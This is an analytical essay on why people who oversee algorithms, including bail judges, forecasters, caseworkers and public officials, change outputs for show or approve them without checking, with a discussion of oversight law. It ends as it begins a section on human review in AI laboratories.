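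Jurors were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

The radiologist's routine also affected the verdict. Penn State describes a follow-up study in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The share was 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the result, although the mistake and the harm were the same. Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may help radiologists think independently,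 but a hospital could also require two readings mainly because they look better in court, even if the second is only a glance.

These experiments measure how people judge doctors and did not observe doctors' own decisions. Participants read short summaries and decided without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. They also judged only cases that had ended in harm. A doctor who is confident that the AI's advice would injure a patient can lower the chance of a lawsuit by rejecting it, because a patient who recovers has no reason to sue.

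### Operators who take the blame for the whole system

People can also take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash and protect the driver. They absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

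One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and misleading readings convinced the operators there was too much water. They shut off pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse. News reports focused on human error. But managers had let a recurring problem with clogged filters continue for weeks, and designers had built a control room that did not show the operators what was happening.

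The operators at Three Mile Island took the blame for overriding an automatic system, but in another of Elish's cases, a person faced blame for not overriding one. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, sat at the wheel. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. Operators who expect blame either way cannot protect themselves with a simple rule such as always following the machine, and may instead try to leave evidence that they were careful.

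An organization may benefit from requiring an employee to approve each of an algorithm's decisions, because it can blame that employee when a decision goes wrong, even if the employee had neither the time nor the information to check it. The disclaimer that Riley describes had the opposite purpose, because the pretrial agency wanted people to blame the software instead of the agency's staff.

Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so these cases cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the public focused on those mistakes and largely overlooked the designers, managers and regulators who had made them more likely.

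### When caution is legitimate

Some crimes are harmful enough to justify caution even when they are unlikely, so an officer who detains someone over a 2% chance of a serious crime isn't necessarily protecting themselves. Detention is justified when the risk is greater than D/H, where D is the harm that detention does to the defendant and everyone else, and H is the harm that the crime would do to its victims and the public.

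Suppose D is 6. The right limit is then 1.5% if H is 400 and 3% if H is 200, so the officer should detain a defendant with a 2% risk in the first case and release the same person in the second. In the earlier example, the officer's own limit was 1% without a recommendation and 2.5% with one, regardless of H and D. The protection from blame that the tool provides therefore brings the officer closer to the right limit if H is 200. If H is 400, it makes the officer too lenient with defendants whose risk is between 1.5% and 2.5%.

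Self-protection is easiest to detect when the possible blame changes but the risk and harm do not. A judge concerned only with public safety has no reason to release more people because a legislature has agreed to share responsibility. Similarly, an officer who fears for future victims should not be relieved when a judge orders the release instead. Someone who is cautious for the public's sake should also consider the harm that caution does, which people who fear blame can easily ignore. McKay describes a Kentucky defendant, charged with drug possession, a gun offence and two traffic violations, who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

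Some of Riley's officers had reasons unrelated to blame. When the tool recommended release for a person charged with arson who had no criminal record, one officer agreed but added a supervised release plan. The officer reasoned that little was known about a person with no history. The plan guarded against a rare disaster with far less burden than jail. The officers who recommended detention for fear of an overdose were concerned for the defendants, but that concern goes beyond the legal purpose of bail, which Albright describes as ensuring court appearance and public safety with the lowest possible bail.

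The seriousness of a charge can also be a good reason for an override. Risk tools usually predict whether a defendant will miss court or face any new arrest, so they may rate someone likely to shoplift as a higher risk than someone with a small chance of committing rape. However, Virginia's tool already uses the type of charge when it turns a risk level into a recommendation. An officer who overrides that recommendation because the charge is serious may be counting the same fact twice.

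A pretrial agency might argue that considering "optics" serves the public, because one notorious crime by a released defendant could turn voters against pretrial release and put many more people in jail. An agency with this concern could adopt a written policy for the charges involved, which defence lawyers could then challenge. Such a challenge is difficult when the decision is left to individual officers. Virginia requires officers to justify formal overrides in writing, but an officer is unlikely to cite how the release would look.

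## Altering outputs for political ends

People with political aims alter outputs to change what others do or believe. Inside an organization, they often want to win a budget, an easier target or an advantage over another department. Public officials may also want to send voters, superiors or the public a message, such as that they are tough on crime or that a president was right.

### Departments that gain from a biased forecast

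Mello (2009), in *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains*, defines game playing as the intentional manipulation of a forecasting process for personal, group or corporate advantage. In earlier management research, Galbraith and Merrill (1996) treated business forecasts as political in *The politics of forecasting*.

Departments alter forecasts for political ends because they use the same forecast for different purposes. The textbook chapter *Sales and operations planning* explains that sales managers may want a low forecast because the company bases their targets on it, or a high one because it leads the factory to make more stock for them to sell. Operations managers are often rewarded for keeping costs down, and a low forecast lets them produce and store less. Finance staff use the forecast to manage investors' expectations, so they may prefer a number the company is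 sure to beat.

SAS's *Gaming the forecast* (2014) summarizes seven games that Mello identified, including "hedging", which means overestimating sales to secure more stock, and "sandbagging", which means underestimating them to keep expectations low. A salesperson can do both by sending a high forecast to the supply planners and a low one to the sales director.

If everyone sees the same forecast, the two incentives partly cancel out. In the earlier model, a payoff of b per unit biases the forecast by b/(2w). Suppose a salesperson gains 6 per unit from extra stock and loses 4 per unit from a harder target, and w is 0.1. The net payoff is 2, so the forecast is 10 units too high. If the company stops basing targets on the forecast, only the payoff of 6 remains, and the bias rises to 30 units. A small bias can therefore result from two strong, opposing incentives, and removing one can make the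 forecast worse.

Another game, "filtering", can make a forecast look more accurate. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that customers will want 1,000 units, but the factory can make only 800. A planner who cuts the forecast to 800 will seem to have predicted sales perfectly, while the algorithm will seem to have missed by 200. If FVA is calculated from sales, the planner will get credit for removing the whole error. The company might never learn that it turned away orders for 200 units. "Enforcing" means keeping the forecast above expected sales so that it matches the company's target. Managers who do this lose an early warning that they will miss the target.

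These descriptions explain why people might play such games, but not how often they do. *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy* (Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım, 2011) describes an experiment on how much a person's role can affect a forecast. The researchers randomly assigned 72 business students to play a marketing director, a production director or a forecasting executive, and gave them sales histories, computer forecasts and scripts describing their roles. Among those who received unaltered computer forecasts, the marketing directors' own forecasts were on average 8.9% too high, the production directors' were 9.4% too low and the forecasting executives' were 0.5% too high. The computer's were 0.6% too low.

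The students had no money at stake, and the scripts encouraged them to take their department's side. The experiment therefore shows that people can easily adopt a department's bias, but not how large the bias is in real companies.

The marketing and production biases almost exactly cancelled out, but the average of the three roles' forecasts still had a typical error of 13.8%, compared with 12.5% for the computer's forecasts. Opposite biases can cancel across many products and still leave larger errors on individual ones. The groups also found it harder to correct forecasts that were too high. When Önkal and colleagues lowered the computer's forecasts by 15%, group discussion cut the typical error from 17.1% to 13.1%. When they raised the forecasts by 15%, discussion cut it only from 19.7% to 17.6%. A department that inflates a forecast may meet less resistance than one that lowers it.

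A case study of a global beverage company found similar biases in practice. Protzner, in *Mind the Gap between Demand and Supply*, followed the company as it moved responsibility for the forecast from the marketing department to the supply chain department. Accuracy improved, but relations between the departments suffered, and the change did not remove their tendencies to forecast too high or too low. (The company later combined the departments' forecasts by formula, one of several ways to reach a consensus forecast.)

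A department's bias may be unintentional. Marketing staff who spend their days promoting a product may sincerely expect it to sell. Flyvbjerg (2022), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, describes a disagreement with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had attributed overly favourable business forecasts mainly to optimism. Flyvbjerg argued that some forecasters "cook" their figures to get projects approved, and that deception and optimism need different remedies. In his account, optimism is the better explanation when political pressure is weak, and deliberate misrepresentation when it is strong. An analyst could look for this pattern by checking whether a department's bias grows when its budget depends on the forecast.

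Political pressure may also make such checks less likely. In *Organizational pressures on forecast evaluation*, Jones, Bretschneider and Gorr (1997) surveyed forecasters in the US federal government and found that organizations under external political pressure were less likely to evaluate the accuracy of their forecasts routinely. The researchers caution that their results have several possible explanations and may not apply to private companies.

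### Sales staff who pretended to use an algorithm

People can also resist an algorithm politically by pretending to follow it. Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021), in *Make way for the algorithms*, studied the sales organization of a telecommunications company that introduced an algorithm to predict what customers would buy. The sales staff, who relied on personal contact and close relationships with customers, did not want the change. They pretended to comply while trying to keep working as before.

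The staff's pretended cooperation backfired by helping the specialists who had introduced the algorithm promote its positive side. That promotion encouraged the staff to pretend more. The company eventually adopted the algorithm fully, and model predictions replaced personal knowledge of customers as the basis for sales.

By pretending to follow the predictions instead of openly overriding them, the staff avoided a confrontation, but managers could not compare the staff's choices with the algorithm's and see where the staff's knowledge of customers was better. Pachidi and colleagues studied one organization, so their findings show that pretending can have this result, not that it usually does. The study also shows that records of compliance can be misleading, because staff may appear to follow an algorithm they are ignoring.

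### Judges before an election

Elections give some judges a reason to agree with an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterward.

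The study covers 38,953 cases heard by 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges were up for reelection in 2017. Angelova and colleagues compared changes in these judges' decisions with changes in the other 38 judges' decisions over the same months. This helps separate the election's effect from that of anything that affected all the judges, such as a rise in crime.

The temporary change suggests that the judges were responding to voters. If they had learned to trust the algorithm more, they would have had no reason to stop following it after the vote. They may have feared personal blame or wanted to show voters that they were strict. The results do not distinguish between these motives.

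The same motive can make overrides more or less common, depending on what the algorithm recommended. Across the study's whole period, the algorithm recommended detention for about 20 of every 100 defendants, and judges released 13 of them. Judges also detained about 10 of the 80 it recommended for release, which makes 23 overrides. Suppose judges then detain three more of every 100 defendants to look strict. If the algorithm recommended detention for those three, overrides fall to 20. If it recommended release, overrides rise to 26. A court that counted only overrides would conclude that judges had come to trust the algorithm more in the first case and less in the second.

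Pretrial misconduct changed little when the judges became stricter. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. But even useful detentions might have had too small an effect to detect. For example, if judges detained an extra 10% of the high-risk group, or 2 of every 100 defendants, and a quarter of them would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, misconduct would fall by only half a case per 100 defendants. The study therefore gives good evidence that elections change judges' decisions, but weaker evidence about whether the extra detentions protected the public.

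### Citing a score only when it helps

A judge can also use a risk score politically without letting it affect the decision. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges from four large US criminal courts and observed 50 hours of bail hearings in one of them. Judges opened most of the hearings by announcing, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." They cited the score when it was politically useful, and otherwise said "despite" the score and briefly explained why they had decided differently.

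In one hearing, a public defender asked the judge to release a defendant who had a low risk score but faced a charge involving a gun with an extended magazine. The judge interrupted and ordered detention, saying that the nature of the charge outweighed the score. The same judge told Esthappan about a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The defendant's long criminal history had produced a high score, which the judge also dismissed.

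Neither decision was necessarily political. The judge said that the tool did not account for weapons, which is a legitimate reason to depart from it. Many people would also agree that an old criminal record is weak evidence of the danger posed by a 62-year-old. Judges also relied on scores for practical reasons, especially when they had only a few minutes and little other information.

Another judge described a clearer political use. When a victim wanted a defendant locked up, the judge would sometimes say that the law and the score required a different decision. The judge told Esthappan, "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification". This judge used the score to defend a lenient decision, but Esthappan found that judges also cited scores selectively to justify punitive ones.

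Selective citation leaves the score unchanged but misleads the public about its influence. Suppose a judge makes 100 decisions without looking at the scores, and 70 happen to match them. If the judge then cites the scores only in those 70 cases, the public may think the scores guided most of the decisions.

Esthappan's study cannot show how often this happens, because it did not compare the reasons judges gave with what influenced them. It also relies mainly on interviews, though the judge's admission of using scores as a justification is persuasive because it is unflattering.

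### The altered hurricane map

A case from the US weather service shows how an official can change a single output to defend an earlier statement. On September 1, 2019, President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit several states, including Alabama, harder than anticipated. About 20 minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham told the public that the storm would not affect Alabama.

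In the Oval Office on September 4, Trump displayed a map that the National Hurricane Center had issued on August 29. The center's forecasters use computer models to predict a storm's path, which the map showed as a white cone. Someone had drawn a black line that extended the cone into Alabama. The line looked like part of the forecast, but it came from neither the models nor the forecasters.

Two days later, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, issued an unsigned statement criticizing the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms that it said were inconsistent with the probabilities in the best available forecasts. The criticism had some basis, since earlier forecasts had given parts of Alabama a small chance of tropical-storm-force winds. But that chance was too small to support the president's claim that the storm would probably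 hit the state.

NOAA asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organization, to investigate complaints about the episode. In 2020 the academy's panel found that NOAA's acting administrator and its former communications director had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy by their part in the statement. The panel concluded that senior officials at the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent department, had largely driven the statement, which was not based on science. The department's inspector general also criticized how officials had produced it.

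The integrity findings covered the statement but not the marker line, because NOAA's policy applies to its own staff and not to the White House. The line was easy to detect because the Hurricane Center's original map was still public. The statement was potentially more damaging because it came from the forecasters' own agency and could discourage them from correcting a politician during an emergency.

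### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

An organization can affect thousands of cases at once by changing the tool its staff use to make decisions. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to keep an arrested person in detention during their immigration case. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of failing to appear. It could originally recommend detention or release, and officers made the final decision.

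In 2017, after Trump ordered an end to what the administration called "catch and release", ICE removed the software's ability to recommend release, so the software could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Reuters reported the change in 2018.

Government records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union show that ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people the software rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% between June 2017 and September 2019. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge found that the office was probably following an unlawful policy of denying release to nearly everyone, and ordered it to consider each person individually.

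The software change may not have caused most of this fall. Officers also knew that the administration wanted more detention, and might have released few people even if the software had still recommended it. But after the change, detaining someone the software would previously have recommended releasing no longer counted as an override. An audit of overrides could therefore have shown better compliance while officers detained many more low-risk people.

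Because the detention software no longer made recommendations to release, an officer who wanted to release a low-risk person also could not cite one to defend the decision. Nor could anyone compare the officer's decision with such a recommendation, as the public could compare the altered hurricane map with the original.

### When officials may overrule a model

Elected officials arguably have the right to overrule a model. An algorithm can estimate how likely a hurricane is to reach a city, but how much inconvenience people should accept to avoid that risk is a value judgment. Voters elect officials partly to make such judgments, so a political reason for rejecting a recommendation may be proper.

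The objection is right about decisions, but it does not justify altering predictions. As with detention, an evacuation is justified when the chance of a hit exceeds the harm the evacuation causes divided by the harm it would prevent in a hit. Suppose a model gives a city a 3% chance of a direct hit, and evacuating would prevent 30 times as much harm in a hit as it causes. The threshold is 1/30, or about 3.3%, so the city should not evacuate. A mayor who puts a higher value on the lives at risk might set the ratio at 50 instead of 30, which lowers the threshold to 2%. The mayor can then order an evacuation and openly defend that judgment without changing the 3% prediction.

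If the mayor instead announces a 20% chance of a hit, the city makes the same decision, but others who use the forecast may make worse ones. A port that closes when the risk reaches 10% would shut needlessly. Residents also couldn't tell that they disagreed with the mayor about values rather than the weather. If the storm missed, they might wrongly conclude that the model was unreliable.

An official who changes an output should therefore say whether the change is a value choice or a better prediction. Someone who claims a better prediction should be able to point to evidence, such as private information, and others should be able to check the prediction against what happens. The marker line on the hurricane map failed this standard because it made a political claim look like part of a forecast. Managers also fail it when they raise a sales forecast only to match a target. They could instead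 keep the target and the forecast as separate numbers, which would also show them how far they expected to fall short.

Recommendations are harder to judge because they combine a prediction with a value choice. Kentucky's lenient bail recommendations were also a political choice, but lawmakers made it through a public law and left the risk levels unchanged, so anyone could see that they had chosen to accept more risk. ICE also kept producing risk ratings and changed only the recommendation. A government may argue for detaining more people, within legal limits, but the name "risk assessment" implies that a recommendation to detain someone reflects that person's risk. ICE's change made a general policy against release look like an assessment of each individual, even for people the software rated low risk.

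## Human oversight in public agencies

When a public agency uses an algorithm to help decide who gets a welfare payment, a visa or parole, lawmakers often expect an employee to catch the algorithm's mistakes. That employee may have the same reasons as a forecaster or a judge to change an output for show, or to approve it without checking it. Oversight laws can strengthen or weaken those reasons, depending on what they require agencies to prove.

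### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that governments use in policing, welfare, migration and the courts. The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

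As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. A July 2026 amendment to the Act set new dates. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to standards bodies missing their deadlines for the technical standards that developers can follow to show compliance. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management.

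Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines decisions made by a computer alone as those without meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An organization therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the result.

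The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The change took effect on February 5, 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. People who face a significant decision of this kind have the right to learn about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under a weaker test for the intelligence services, a decision does not count as entirely automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

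The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rule in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, a reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the decision and act before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. In May, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reported evidence that organizations were applying the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. The final guidance had still not been published in November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

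In the United States, the main federal guidance has been memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

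### Whether the rules ask if interventions help

These rules require that a person be able to intervene, but they set no test of whether interventions improve decisions. Article 14 comes closest, because it says oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could argue that an overseer who makes decisions worse does not meet that aim. But the article mentions only the danger of relying too much on a system, not that of rejecting good advice. The American memorandum requires agencies to test the AI, but an agency could do this without measuring whether its staff's changes improve decisions.

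Knowing about automation bias may also do little to help a reviewer who has two minutes per case. The law journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the Act focuses on developers and so does not adequately address how design and working context cause the bias.

The UK rule could encourage needless changes. An agency that can show meaningful human involvement does not have to offer the rights that come with solely automated decisions. If its reviewers occasionally change an output, the agency can cite those changes as evidence that their involvement is more than what the ICO calls a "token gesture". The ICO's criteria do not require any particular number of changes, and this risk is inferred from the rule rather than observed in an agency.

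### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argues that the policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Studies suggest that people often miss an algorithm's errors and override it when they should not. The policies also make faulty or controversial tools seem safe to adopt. If a tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who had the final say, which puts that employee in the position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

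Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool.

Green's claim that people fail at oversight has more direct support than the claim that oversight policies legitimize bad tools. Researchers have observed such failures many times, including among the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm they overrode. The second claim is mainly an inference about politics. To confirm it, someone would have to find agencies that adopted a tool only because a human would oversee it.

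The best reply to Green is that a flawed tool with human oversight should be compared with the same tool without it. Call screeners in Allegheny County often made the right decision when a fault had given them the wrong score. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, also cite research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that the screeners' overrides made decisions less racially biased than the tool's would have been alone. Lawmakers can add that they never meant oversight to work by itself, since Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems and refers in particular to risks that persist after developers have met the others.

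This reply shows that oversight can work, but not that it works in a given agency. Allegheny's screeners could check a family's original records, which an employee who sees only a score cannot do. Green's demand for evidence is therefore still reasonable, because an agency with overseers as capable as Allegheny's should be able to meet it.

### Caseworkers who edited children's scores

Saxena and Guha studied an agency where staff changed an algorithm's inputs and then used its outputs. The agency, a private non-profit in a Midwestern US city, serves foster children and their families under contract to the state. Over two years, the researchers observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 people, mostly experienced staff.

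The state required the agency to use an algorithm based on an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). A caseworker scores each child on 104 items, using information from the foster parents, within 30 days of the child's arrival or move to a new home and every six months after that. The algorithm then recommends mental health services, determines which of five levels of foster home the child needs, and calculates how much the state pays the foster parents.

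Some of the staff's edits to scores made good use of information the algorithm did not have. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS covered only the previous 30 days of behaviour, so staff changed the scores in advance.

Other edits made the scores describe the child less accurately. Caseworkers thought most payments were too low and feared losing scarce foster homes, so they exaggerated children's needs. Some foster parents demanded this. A supervisor said that parents who had received $1,500 for one child expected $1,500 for the next. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre with no openings, staff also changed scores so that they could place the child in a group home or foster home, even one poorly equipped for the child's needs. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues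 how to raise payments without attracting attention.

Caseworkers made many of these edits to help the child rather than for show. For example, a caseworker might inflate a score to keep a child in a stable home, even though this made the score less accurate. Saxena and Guha call this "repair work" because staff were making up for a badly designed tool. Under the tool, payments to foster parents fell as a child's behaviour improved, so those who helped a child most could end up earning less.

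The edits made to fit available places are harder to defend. They could make an agency's files show a child in the recommended type of home when the agency had no suitable place to offer. Hiding the shortage would protect the agency, but this is an inference, and the researchers do not report that staff intended it. The researchers report that children went to services they did not need and that the data no longer reflected children's mental health needs. They did not count the edits, so their study cannot show how common each kind was.

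### How the same incentives cause needless changes and rubber-stamping

A caseworker can alter some outputs and rubber-stamp others for the same reasons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose openly overriding the algorithm would cause the caseworker 8 units of trouble with supervisors, while quietly editing a score would cause 2. In one case, a different outcome would benefit the caseworker by 5 units because it would keep a foster parent from quitting, so the caseworker edits the score and approves the new recommendation. In another case, the recommendation is wrong for the child, but correcting it would benefit the caseworker by only 1 unit, so the caseworker approves it unchanged.

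The agency's records would show no overrides in either case. If managers raised the burden of an override further, say to 12 units, the caseworker would behave the same way. Pretrial officers in Virginia got around a limit on overrides, which shows that staff do look for less visible alternatives.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The staff said they felt pressure from management not to disagree with the risk scores too often. According to Saxena and Guha, the study also found that screeners received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and played a game together to learn more about it. The interviews are direct evidence that staff felt pressure. It is reasonable to infer that this pressure led them to approve recommendations they would otherwise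 have rejected, but interviews cannot measure how often that happened.

Managers who reward disagreement can also lead reviewers to approve some outputs unread and change others for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose an agency expects each reviewer to change about 5 outputs in every 100, as proof of active review, and to finish 100 cases a day. A reviewer can meet both targets by approving 95 cases unread and changing five in which either decision would be easy to defend. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them. Adding a target for overrides would not give reviewers more time to examine each case.

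### Staff who almost never disagree

Poland began using an algorithm to profile unemployed people in 2014. It scored their interview answers and placed them in one of three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas et al., 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. *AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) lists the reported reasons they rarely made changes, which were too little time to consider the details, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the algorithm was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found that the rules on profiling lacked a proper basis in statute.

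Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or be violent, and the result can influence parole decisions. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that officials disagreed with the tool in 3.2% of cases.

Neither rate proves that staff were rubber-stamping, because the statistics don't distinguish an official who agrees with a score after an hour's thought from one who agrees after five seconds. In Catalonia, prison professionals also supply many of the judgments that go into the score, so the score may match their opinion because it is partly based on it. The Polish evidence of rubber-stamping is stronger because the reported reasons include haste and fear. But the Polish figure includes only formal changes, so it would exclude cases where a clerk altered an answer during the interview to get a different result.

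However, a low rate does limit how much good the overseers can have done. If Polish clerks changed 0.58% of the results, they cannot have corrected more than 58 mistakes in every 10,000 cases by overriding them. If the algorithm put 5% of people in the wrong group, at least 442 of the 500 mistakes remained. (The 5% is invented, and people may disagree about which group is wrong.)

### Why an override rate cannot show that oversight works

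A higher override rate is no better as evidence. Suppose four offices each handle 1,000 cases with the same algorithm, which is wrong in 100 cases at each office. Each case has two possible answers, so an override either corrects a mistake or creates one.

| Office | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Override rate | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 60 | 40 | 10% | 80 |
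| Random changes | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| A few obvious corrections | 5 | 1 | 0.6% | 96 |
| No changes | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The first two offices have the same override rate, but one removes a fifth of the mistakes and the other nearly doubles them. The third office makes about half as many mistakes as the second, even though it would look negligent by comparison if judged by its override rate.

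More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and f the share of right outputs that they override. The override rate is

eh + (1 − e)f

and the reduction in the share of cases with a mistake is

eh − (1 − e)f

The rate adds together the useful and harmful overrides, while the benefit depends on the difference between them. Oversight reduces mistakes only if

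h/f > (1 − e)/e

When an algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers reduce errors overall only if they are more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If the algorithm is wrong only 2% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely. Reviewers who change a few outputs to look active therefore do more net harm as algorithms improve, because fewer of their changes happen to correct a mistake.

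This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. An agency that considers wrongly refusing a benefit five times as bad as wrongly granting one should weight the mistakes accordingly, and might then favor overrides that increase the total number of mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, including harm caused by the human intervention itself. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a "handover", a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In "error detection", the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In "synergy", the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In their account, only synergy reduces both the risks from the AI and the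 risks that human intervention introduces. The second office in the table could claim to be detecting errors, since it corrects ten, but it is far from synergy.

Their framework also includes a template in which organizations list the risks of the oversight task itself. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system with two designated overseers, they noticed that each might leave responsibility to the other. Article 14 could create the same risk by requiring two people to confirm a biometric match, though its requirement that they check separately should help.

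In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently. They note that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial. The Polish system would fit their description if the reported reasons for agreement were typical. Both this paper and the one by Gaube and colleagues are conceptual. They offer ways to examine an agency's oversight but no data on how often it fails.

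Frequent overrides are as ambiguous as rare ones, because they may mean the tool is bad. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that intervention should be the exception, and that an organization whose staff must intervene routinely should replace or reconfigure the AI. By that standard, the constant edits at the foster care agency were more a reason to separate payments from the assessment of a child's needs than to police the caseworkers.

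Kasneci and Kasneci suggest testing whether reviewers can tell good outputs from bad by measuring how long they spend on each case and planting errors to see how many they catch. Planted errors give an estimate of h, but a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all of them. An agency would also need to include outputs it has independently confirmed to be right and count how many the reviewer overrides, which gives an estimate of f.

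This works best for mistakes that someone can verify, such as the false zeros in Allegheny County's data. It is much harder for predictions about individuals. If a tool gives a prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending and the prisoner does not reoffend, the estimate may still have been correct. An agency can therefore judge overrides of these predictions only by comparing outcomes across many cases.

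## Human oversight in AI laboratories

People at AI laboratories check what AI systems produce at many stages, from grading the data that trains a model to deciding whether to release it. There is very little direct evidence about why they change or stop what they check. Company reports and academic studies record how often people approve, reject or interrupt AI systems, but most of those people work outside the laboratories, and the records don't show their motives. The predictions below are therefore extrapolations from the evidence about forecasters, judges, freelancers and caseworkers in earlier sections.

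Which motive matters most should depend on who sees a reviewer's choices, who gets the blame for a failure, what counts as a contribution and whether anyone learns the correct answer. The table gives plausible answers to these questions for a typical laboratory, but they are assumptions rather than findings.

| Review point | Who sees the choice | Who gets the blame | What counts as a contribution | Does a correct answer emerge? |
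|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling and grading training data | Supervisors | Rarely one annotator | Finished items, sometimes corrections | For some items |
| Approving an agent's actions | Usually only the user | The user | Finishing the task | Sometimes, if an action does damage |
| Reviewing code and research | The author and the team | The author and the reviewer | Comments and requested changes | Often for code, rarely for research ideas |
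| Editing risk reports | Colleagues see drafts, outsiders the final text | The company and its leaders | Changes to wording and conclusions | Rarely |
| Deciding on release | Staff, investors, governments and the public | The company's leaders | The decision itself | Seldom, if the company holds the model back |

### Labelling and grading training data

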